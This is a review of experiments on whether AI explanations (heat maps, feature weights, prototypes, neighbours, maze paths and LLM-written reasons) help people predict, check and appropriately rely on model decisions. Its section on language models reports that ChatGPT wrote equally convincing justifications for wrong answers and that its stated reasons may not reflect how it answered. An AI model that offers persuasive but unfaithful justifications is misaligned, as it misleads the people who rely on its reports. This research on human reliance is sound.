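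With these explanations, people predicted 94.5% of the decisions on huskies and wolves and 86.1% on leaves, more than with any of the six highlighting methods. On foxes, the hardest task, they predicted only 52.2%, below the decision-only group's 59.9%. The decision-only figures are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so Fel and colleagues seem to have compared new participants with the old group instead of randomly assigning people to both.

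*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers this work, concludes that heat maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

### More training examples

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the protocol with 465 participants and longer rounds of 5, 10 and 15 training images. It replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. The paper's own method finds a small set of features that can reproduce the network's decision. It then blurs parts of the image until a feature switches off, and draws a box around the region whose blurring switched it off. The table shows how prediction of the husky and wolf decisions changed over the rounds in all three papers.

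| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colin and colleagues (5 images per round)** | | | |
| Decision only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| **Fel and colleagues (same protocol)** | | | |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| **Geng and colleagues (5, 10 and 15 images)** | | | |
| Decision only | 65.7% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| CRAFT | 55.5% | 60.8% | 65.3% |
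| VisionLogic | 74.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

People who saw VisionLogic's explanations gained 15 points between the first and second rounds but only one point in the third, even though the third round had the most training images. The decision-only group gained less than five points over the whole experiment. Examples alone taught people little about this network, presumably because they looked at the animals and nothing directed them to the background. Once an explanation had drawn attention to the background, a few more examples were enough to confirm the rule. The test images changed from round to round, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the changes in score.

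More examples didn't help people predict the decisions about foxes. In the 2025 experiment, the decision-only group predicted 84.1%, 89.0% and 84.1% of the decisions in the three rounds, and the VisionLogic group predicted 84.1%, 84.5% and 82.9%. Both did far better than the earlier decision-only group, which scored roughly 60%, so the network's decisions on these images must have been easier to guess. With otters and beavers, the VisionLogic group averaged 98% and the decision-only group 89%, but this difference was not statistically significant. VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation only on huskies and wolves.

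In an experiment by CRAFT's inventors, people who saw its explanations predicted nearly every husky and wolf decision. But when Geng and colleagues tested CRAFT, the people who saw its explanations did worse than the decision-only group. This may be because Geng and colleagues showed every method's explanations as boxes on the image, to make the comparison even, while CRAFT's inventors had used heat maps and crops. The images and participants also differed. On this task, each team's own method came first in its own experiment, so a test by a group with no method of its own would be stronger evidence than either result.

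### Film reviews and income records

Colin and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal, which used two small neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

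Students predicted the network's decisions in two tests. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the same predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the network's decision and a slightly altered version of the case, and predicted whether the decision would change. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original decision.

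The network labelled one test review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME had given positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which remained, so a careful reader could infer that the label would not change. Participants gave three right answers out of six before seeing explanations from LIME or from a method based on typical cases, and five out of six afterwards.

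Such successes were rare. Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the decisions on reviews and 70.7% of those on income. The table shows how many percentage points they gained afterwards, with both tests combined.

| | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for the most important words or facts) | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually guarantees the decision) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
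| Prototype (the most similar typical case) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (small edits that reverse the decision) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal split the results by type of test, prototypes gave a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test but none in the forward test. Both gains are uncertain because the two analyses made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in that many. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, though they gained almost nothing from them on income records. Four explanations at once may have been too much to take in.

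Colin and colleagues also criticise the 2020 test because everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. To avoid this, they gave each of their own participants only one condition. But most of the gains in the 2020 test were so small that practice can't have added much.

The prototypes in this experiment were single typical cases. Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo had argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) that people also need to see "criticisms", cases that the typical ones represent badly. This matters particularly for prediction tests. A typical wolf photograph can show how a network treats ordinary wolves, but half of the test cases may be ones the network gets wrong, and these are often unusual images. None of the experiments described here compared typical cases alone with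 a mixture of typical and unusual ones.

### Telling the model's answer from the right answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether people can use explanations to spot errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, mostly on bird identification. They hid the species names so that participants had to judge from the explanations rather than their own knowledge of birds.

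Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. Grad-CAM explains an existing network, while BagNet is itself a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are networks that compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are small patches of training images that the network treats as typical of a class. In one task, participants saw a single decision with its explanation and said whether they thought the decision was correct.

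| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed right decisions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed wrong decisions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Discrimination (d′), from these averages | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

People believed most of the wrong decisions with every method, and with Grad-CAM and ProtoTree they could hardly tell wrong decisions from right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and attribute it to the explanations. However, no group judged the decisions without explanations, because the names were hidden and people would have had nothing to judge from. So people may tend to accept a decision whatever they see beside it. Either way, these explanations weren't enough to expose the errors.

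In another task, participants saw four possible decisions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick both the correct one and the one the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. This gap is probably the clearest evidence that predicting a model and checking it are separate skills. With BagNet, people did little better than guessing at either (30.0% and 32.0%).

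Other researchers have objected to how *HIVE* presented the prototype networks. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) points out that participants didn't see the similarity values these networks calculate, and argues that detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. Colin and colleagues think it unfair to simplify some explanations and then compare them with others. Kim and colleagues simplified them because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points, and participants worked through only the last two.

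More detail might not have helped much, because people's judgments of which patches looked alike differed from the networks' similarity scores. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06, close to zero. An explanation of the form "this part looks like that part" is hard to check if the reader can't see the resemblance.

### Looking for a cue that the model shouldn't use

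Someone who audits a model wants to know whether the model as a whole relies on something irrelevant. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Such a network may do well in tests at one hospital and fail at another.

To study whether explanations reveal such faults, the researchers deliberately built faulty models. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image of a child before puberty. A network trained to estimate bone age from this set learns to use the tag. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the blur is much harder to notice.

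The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the affected class. They then counted how many images switched to that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and class they tested.

In the experiment with people, 200 participants judged networks that identify dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for use. The researchers told one group that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue and told the other nothing. Participants saw the network's decisions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

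- a SmoothGrad heat map
- the training images that had most influenced the decision
- scores for how much the network's decision depended on named concepts, such as stripes

None of the explanations helped participants detect the fault unless they already knew about the possible cue. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only if the cue was visible. This is perhaps unsurprising, because someone has to name a concept before the method can score it. A score for "stripes" lets an auditor check directly whether the model relies on stripes, but only if the auditor already suspects that it does.

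Comparisons of the explanations for faulty and normal networks suggest why people struggled. On images without the cue, the explanations were too similar to reveal the fault reliably, so an auditor who looks only at such images may see no sign of it. On images with the cue, heat maps marked a visible tag or stripe when the network relied on it, but they were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes marked a cue that the network did not rely on, so a bright patch on the hospital's tag doesn't prove that the network is faulty.

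Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using heat maps to confirm a specific suspicion. They advise the auditor to choose images that contain the suspected cue and generate the heat map for the class that the cue might indicate. Their 2020 study found that some heat maps and influential training images could reveal an irrelevant cue, but the cue there was known in advance.

These results seem to conflict with the husky and wolf task, where heat maps helped even though nobody told participants about the background. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Every photograph of a husky or wolf has a background, so the cue was always there to highlight. Participants also knew that the network made mistakes and that their job was to work out its rule. In the dog-breed task, participants had to decide whether to recommend a network, and the uninformed group had no particular reason to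 distrust it. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

Other work also suggests that people struggle to identify a cue for themselves. Colin and colleagues report that Sixt and colleagues created artificial images so that they knew exactly which features biased a network, then asked people to identify those features. Neither concepts nor altered versions of the images helped people more than no explanation.

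*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting an unknown cue. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would mean that the explanations contain enough information to reveal the fault, but an auditor would still have to notice that information and understand it.

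## Experiments that compare advice with and without explanations

Most people who use a model get its advice on one case, perhaps with an explanation, and then have to give an answer. Early experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people who saw them did better than people who worked alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in nearly all of these experiments the model was better at the task than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with explained advice, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than people, they can improve just by accepting more of its decisions.

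### Advice from a model that is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Some online workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from a practice book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and report about 100 in each group. The larger bonuses started above 90% accuracy, so copying the model on every review would not earn them.

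One group on each task worked alone. The other groups saw the model's decision with a confidence score, and most also saw an explanation. On the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the model's answer and, for some groups, words that counted towards the other answer. An adaptive version highlighted words for both answers only when the model's confidence was below its median. Some people instead saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, to test how much people could gain from better highlighting. The researchers found no program that could explain the law questions, so one of them wrote short arguments for both right and wrong answers.

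On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's decision and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the model alone. When they also saw one-sided highlighting, they were right 88% of the time. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and neither were the differences on books or law questions. The hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's. On every task, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone, even without explanations.

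The explanations did change what people accepted. On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw one-sided explanations were more accurate than the confidence group when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people who saw the same kind of highlighting did about 5% better than the confidence group when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people. Since participants saw the right answer after every review, they may have learned to ignore the model.

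The confidence score was also hard to improve on. The model got eight reviews wrong in each set of 50, and seven of them were in the half where it was less confident. A person who read that half more carefully would have looked closely at nearly every error. The adaptive version made people disagree more often with the decisions in the less confident half, but 18 of those 25 decisions were right, so doubting them all could cause about as many mistakes as it prevented.

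People still liked the adaptive version with hand-picked phrases. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the decision and confidence. The gaps were similar on the other two tasks, again without a significant gain in accuracy.

Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on predictions of people's income and rearrest. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports that explanations did not improve decisions in these tasks either. A careful reader can settle whether a review is positive, but the information given in tasks like these does not settle the answer. Even with a perfect account of the model's reasons, nobody could tell from a person's record whether the police will arrest him again.

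### Guessing ages with good and bad heat maps

If people use an explanation to judge a decision, a bad explanation should make them more sceptical. Testing this requires changing the explanation while keeping the decision the same. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) did this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 online workers who guessed people's ages from photographs.

Every group that got advice saw predictions from the same model, which was about as good at the task as people are. Some groups also saw heat maps, of which there were three kinds. The first came from the model itself and mostly marked the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. The second came from another model, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so it often marked the background as well. The third marked random spots near the edge of the picture and didn't come from any model.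 The instructions explained how to read a heat map and asked people to consider it.

| | Average error in years (95% interval) | How reasonable the explanations seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | |
| Model alone | 8.5 (8.3 to 8.7) | |
| Decision only | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | |
| With the model's own heat map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | 5.37 |
| With a heat map from the badly trained model | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | 5.05 |
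| With a random heat map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's average error by about a year and a half. The heat maps did not significantly change that error, whatever their quality. They also didn't significantly change trust, which Chu and colleagues measured as the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction. But the estimates are imprecise enough that a random heat map could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction without the experiment reliably detecting it.

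Some participants noticed the bad heat maps. One complained that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model was bad at finding the face but that its age estimates sounded mostly right, and went along with them. On average, participants rated even the random heat maps above the middle of the scale.

The person who "went along" was acting reasonably, because the predictions shown with the random heat maps came from the good model. Anyone who discounted them would have thrown away useful advice. The experiment shows that people put little weight on an explanation's quality. No group saw strange heat maps with predictions from a broken model, so we don't know what people would do in that case.

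Simpler changes did as well as the best heat map. People who were shown the model as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, had an average error of 8.0 years, and so did people who saw a range of likely ages instead of a single number. A range also lets people see when the model is unsure. Among the three best versions, the range was the only one that did not significantly harm guesses when the person judged a photograph well and the model judged it badly.

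### Knowing enough to disagree

One possible explanation for these weak results is that highlighting shows which features the model used, but a person looking for errors also needs to know which features it should have used. In a theoretical paper, Chacha Chen, Shi Feng, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan argue that people detect errors by comparing the model's reasons with their own knowledge of which features matter and in what direction. Fok gives their example of a scan for prostate cancer, where a heat map won't help unless the doctor knows where the prostate is and that dark areas suggest a tumour.

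Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), a different group led by Valerie Chen, watched people make this comparison in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the think-aloud experiment in which people saw neighbours with both their true labels and the model's labels. Half of the 26 participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others picked a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone answered 16 cases alone, then saw them again with the model's decision and either LIME's feature weights or the two nearest neighbours as an explanation. The model was wrong on six of the 16.

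| Share of right answers | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With two labelled neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People sometimes overrode the model because they had a firm view of the answer before they looked at the explanation. One participant ignored the model because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. In other cases, people disagreed with how much weight the model gave a feature, for example when it gave little weight to age, or they saw signs that the model couldn't handle the case.

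Feature weights interfered with participants' firm views. One participant said that coloured words in a biography made them "think less". In eight cases on the income task, someone who had been right alone accepted a wrong decision when shown feature weights. In five of those cases, the person said that their own sense of the answer was weak and deferred to the model. People can't use their knowledge of the subject to catch an error if the explanation discourages them from relying on it.

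The neighbours helped mainly by showing where the model had failed before. People saw neighbours in 78 judgments where the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they gave the right answer only 14 times. In the 130 judgments where the model was right, it had never been wrong about both neighbours. In this sample, then, the model's decision was always wrong when it had been wrong about both neighbours, but this pattern appeared for less than a third of the errors.

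These results come from only 26 people, most of whom worked with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The study also had no condition in which people saw only the model's decision. A line of text such as "the model often fails on cases like this" might have helped as much as the neighbours did.

### Being able to check the answer

Knowledge of the subject can't fully account for whether explanations help. The workers in the beer-review experiment could read a review as well as anyone, and highlighting still didn't help them. Fok proposes a stricter requirement, that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

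He contrasts two examples of highlighted text. In the first, a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia needs to check nothing else. In the second, a system is asked whether a film review is positive, answers "yes", and highlights the praise for the special effects in the opening lines. The highlighting may show faithfully what the model used, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and a reader can find that out only by reading the rest.

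Fok gives two reasons why people can seldom catch a model's mistakes by looking for bad explanations. A model often makes a mistake for a believable reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and people may then reject a right answer. Even someone who correctly rejects a decision saves no time, because they must then solve the problem from scratch.

Verification is worth a lot when it works. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and a person who works alone is right with probability h. If the explanation always reveals whether the model is right, the person can accept its right decisions and solve the other cases alone:

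accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok's example, the model is right only 10% of the time, yet it raises the accuracy of a person who is right 80% of the time alone to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. For the beer reviews, with a = 0.84 and h = 0.82, the formula gives 97%. That assumes people do as well on the reviews the model gets wrong as on the rest, which is doubtful. Even so, an explanation that worked could have raised accuracy well above the 89% that people reached.

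Some explanations can verify only one kind of answer. A drawn path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. Fok also predicts that changing the question can make the same explanation useless. If a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show which is nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would. These are conjectures, and the paper has no experiment of its own.

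Fok also objects to counting every accepted error as over-reliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999%. Accepting the model's decision is then sensible, even in the rare case where it is wrong. He prefers to ask whether the person defers to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is fairer to the person, but the experimenter must estimate those chances for each case. Comparing how often people accept right and wrong decisions over many cases avoids some of the unfairness, since one unlucky case hardly changes either rate.

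### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. A person can accept the model's decision without effort, or can check it, which takes time and thought but avoids mistakes. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile, as does a greater reward for being right.

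They tested this with 731 people in five studies, using mazes with four possible exits. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in trial runs. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without any, so that their opinion of the AI would stay roughly constant.

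The maze results described earlier, on highlighted paths and written directions, come from the first two studies. The table gives estimates for these and two of the later studies. A positive number means people accepted fewer wrong exits in the condition named first. The numbers appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, the 1.74 for hard mazes means the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path.

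| Comparison | Mazes | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path against decision only | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path against written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Path that stops at the wall against decision only | Hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
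| Bonus of 50 cents a maze against 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| Highlighted path against decision only, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but the interval for that effect includes zero. In hard mazes, people with the path were also more accurate overall, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The third study made mistakes increasingly easy to see. One version of the path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed. Another turned blue from that point on, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong exits. So over-reliance can fall to zero, or close to it, when an explanation makes the error obvious. With so few people, and only about three wrong exits each, the true rate could still be a few per cent.

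In the fourth study, 114 people did half of their mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was 50 cents.

The last study measured how much money people would give up for an explanation. For each maze, 76 people chose between seeing only the AI's decision, for 100 credits, and seeing an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits, rose whenever a person turned the explanation down and fell whenever they took it. After five choices, it was near the point where the person had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions, and 17 more for a path in a medium maze than in an easy one. The order of these values fits the account, but the sums were tiny. In a medium maze, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so 19 credits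 come to about two cents.

Explanations are easy to check in a maze. Everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall, and every wrong decision in this study came with a path that crossed one. Real heat maps don't reveal a model's mistakes so reliably. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used flawless explanations so that explanation quality wouldn't confound the results, and they leave open what happens with ordinary ones. They also report that some participants found the mazes fun, and that small changes to the screen, such as a progress bar, affected the results of their trial runs.

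### Where the accounts predict different results

In an easy maze, the highlighted path lets people verify the exit completely, but it made no difference because solving the maze took hardly any effort. Being able to verify an answer is therefore not enough if people could have found it as quickly without the explanation. Fok's account allows for this, since he treats verification as a matter of degree and says that an explanation must reduce the effort it takes. But his account gives no particular reason to expect people to check more when they are paid more. That expectation follows from the idea that people choose whether to check, and the bonus study supports it.

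The disagreement with the knowledge account is clearer for harder tasks. Explanations should become more useful when a task gets harder because it takes more work. A large maze, for example, takes more work than a small one, but the rule for checking a path is the same. Other tasks, such as reading a difficult scan, are hard because few people know what to look for. Explanations may become less useful as this kind of difficulty grows, because fewer people can judge the reasons.

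Vasconcelos and colleagues think that the written arguments for the law questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues were too much work to check. It is just as possible that participants read the arguments closely and could not see the flaw. Offering some participants a higher bonus would distinguish these possibilities, because it could make them read more carefully but would not teach them logic. Bansal and colleagues paid everyone the same 30 cents per right answer on these questions, so their experiment does not allow this comparison.

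The result for labelled neighbours in Chen and colleagues' experiment is hard to reconcile with Fok's argument. Participants who saw two similar people with known incomes achieved complementary performance, even though those incomes don't prove what a third person earns. Fok might reply that participants could have done as well with just the decision and a confidence score. He makes this point about an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, in which people achieved complementary performance whether they saw nearest neighbours or only decisions and confidence scores.

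### Do people read the explanation at all?

All three accounts assume that people look at the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, assumed the same when designing an online study, but found they were wrong. Participants saw facts about 15 university students, such as grades and tuition debt, and predicted who would drop out. They first answered alone, then saw the model's decision and gave a final answer. The model was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw the importance of each fact as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

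In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had this test and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the model's advice in 44.8% of cases.

Participants weren't simply clicking through, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice. Those who took under two seconds over their final answer were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over 20 seconds, probably because the quick answers were easy ones. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where every participant who had the test had already given the right answer and the model agreed. Few people would study the reasons for something they already believe, and participants generally took only about half as long over their final answer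 when the model agreed with them.

When the model disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.4 for these cases alone. Text and bar charts made switching more likely, but not in a useful way. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text barely distinguished right advice from wrong, switching 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience who saw the same text distinguished them better, switching 51.1% of the time when the advice was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

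These subgroups are small, and the researchers did not test the differences between them. The formats are also hard to compare because people who saw text or bar charts took part in a second round, after Spillner and colleagues had replaced a scripted model with a trained one. Some of the extra switching may come from the new model's decisions or the content of its explanations.

It is also unclear whether the mere presence of an explanation persuades people. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation program nearly as much as real ones. In their own maze experiment, however, people given written directions accepted about as many wrong exits as people given no explanation. A long list of left and right turns may be too obviously unhelpful to reassure anyone, whereas a fluent paragraph about a student's grades sounds like a reason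 to accept the advice.

### Making people think first

Designers can try to slow down people who skip the explanation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explained advice with three designs that made people think, for example by having them answer first or wait for the advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the three designs led people to accept fewer of the model's decisions, both wrong and right.

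Chen and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, saying that people got better at choosing when to rely on the model. Both descriptions can be true only if acceptance of wrong decisions fell by more than acceptance of right ones. Otherwise the designs just made people less likely to accept the model's decisions in general. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that a person who has to work out an answer anyway no longer saves much effort by accepting the model's.

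Other evidence on having people answer before they see the model's prediction is mixed. According to Spillner and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that it improved joint performance, while Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that it made people less likely to agree with the model. It didn't help in the age-guessing experiment, where people who answered first were off by an average of 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for people who saw the prediction straight away. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, the longer participants spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. This makes people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to correct their own mistakes when the advice is good.

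### A count across 29 comparisons

Fok lists 29 combinations of a study and a task, and records whether people with explained advice achieved complementary performance. They did not in 21 of the combinations, most of which used feature highlighting. In three others they did, but so did people who saw only the decision and its confidence. The remaining five, where only explained advice led to complementary performance, are a trivia game, questions about Wikipedia articles, the mazes, and two experiments in which people could question a language model about its answer. Fok classifies the explanations in these five, and in none of the other 24, as letting people verify the answer.

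The match is close enough to raise suspicion, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. Some of their decisions are debatable. They count the trivia game by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed a trivia study by Feng among those without complementary performance because the system was better than top players.

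Complementary performance is also a poor test of what an explanation adds. The meal study counts as a failure by this measure because people with explained advice were slightly less accurate than the simulated AI. But they did better than people who saw the same advice without explanations, so the explanations may have helped. With the beer reviews, every group that got the model's advice beat the model, but explanations made no significant difference.

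A count like this also gives a study of 30 people the same weight as one of 1,000. It doesn't include effect sizes, so it can't show how much explanations help or harm on average. Estimating that would require combining results from only the experiments with a decision-only condition, with separate estimates of how much explanations changed people's acceptance of right and wrong decisions.

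## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Most of the comparisons that Fok counted used highlighted words or pixels as the explanation. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons instead, and people tend to find such text convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which users found short stories based on SHAP's output more convincing than the output alone in 93% of cases. The stories helped people understand the model but did not affect whether they agreed with it.

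A language model can write reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain, for each of 12 factual questions, why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Participants rated how well each explanation justified its answer. The average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

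These reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them thought its supporting details described fairly faithfully how it had found the answer. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. One said that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find that useful.

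### Exam problems with reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of written explanation. In the experiment, 125 people judged a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics but could rarely solve such problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

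The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that makes its full reasoning trace available. Each group of 25 people saw the answers in one of five forms:

- the answer alone (the decision-only condition)
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by another model
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model gave reasons why it was correct
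- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why it might be correct and why it might be wrong

| | Correct judgements | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (d′), from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
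| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Acceptance rates for wrong answers come out nearly the same when calculated from recall and accuracy. The paper also lists each group's recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. When half of the answers are wrong, the acceptance rate for wrong answers equals 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. This gives about 53% for the decision-only group, 55% with traces, 52% with summaries, 58% with one-sided explanations and 47% with two-sided ones.

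In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the decision, and about as many wrong ones. They judged answers as accurately as people who saw two-sided explanations, and told right answers from wrong ones about as well. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

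The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. People shown traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, while people shown two-sided explanations accepted 57.3%. The decision-only group also accepted 57.3%, so two-sided explanations changed which answers people accepted but not how many.

Which type of explanation is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. If it were right 80% of the time and people kept the same acceptance rates, 69% of their judgements would be correct with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations.

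The one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, which makes them the best fit for the paper's conclusion, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

### How the paper measures false trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the decision-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. Yet they write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the decision-only condition. In a footnote, they attribute the decision-only figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer that came without reasons.

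False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. People shown one-sided explanations accepted 58% of wrong answers, compared with 54% in the decision-only group, and their false trust was lower only because they also accepted many more right answers. The share of wrong answers people accept is a better measure of the risk of persuasion, and only the one-sided explanations increased it.

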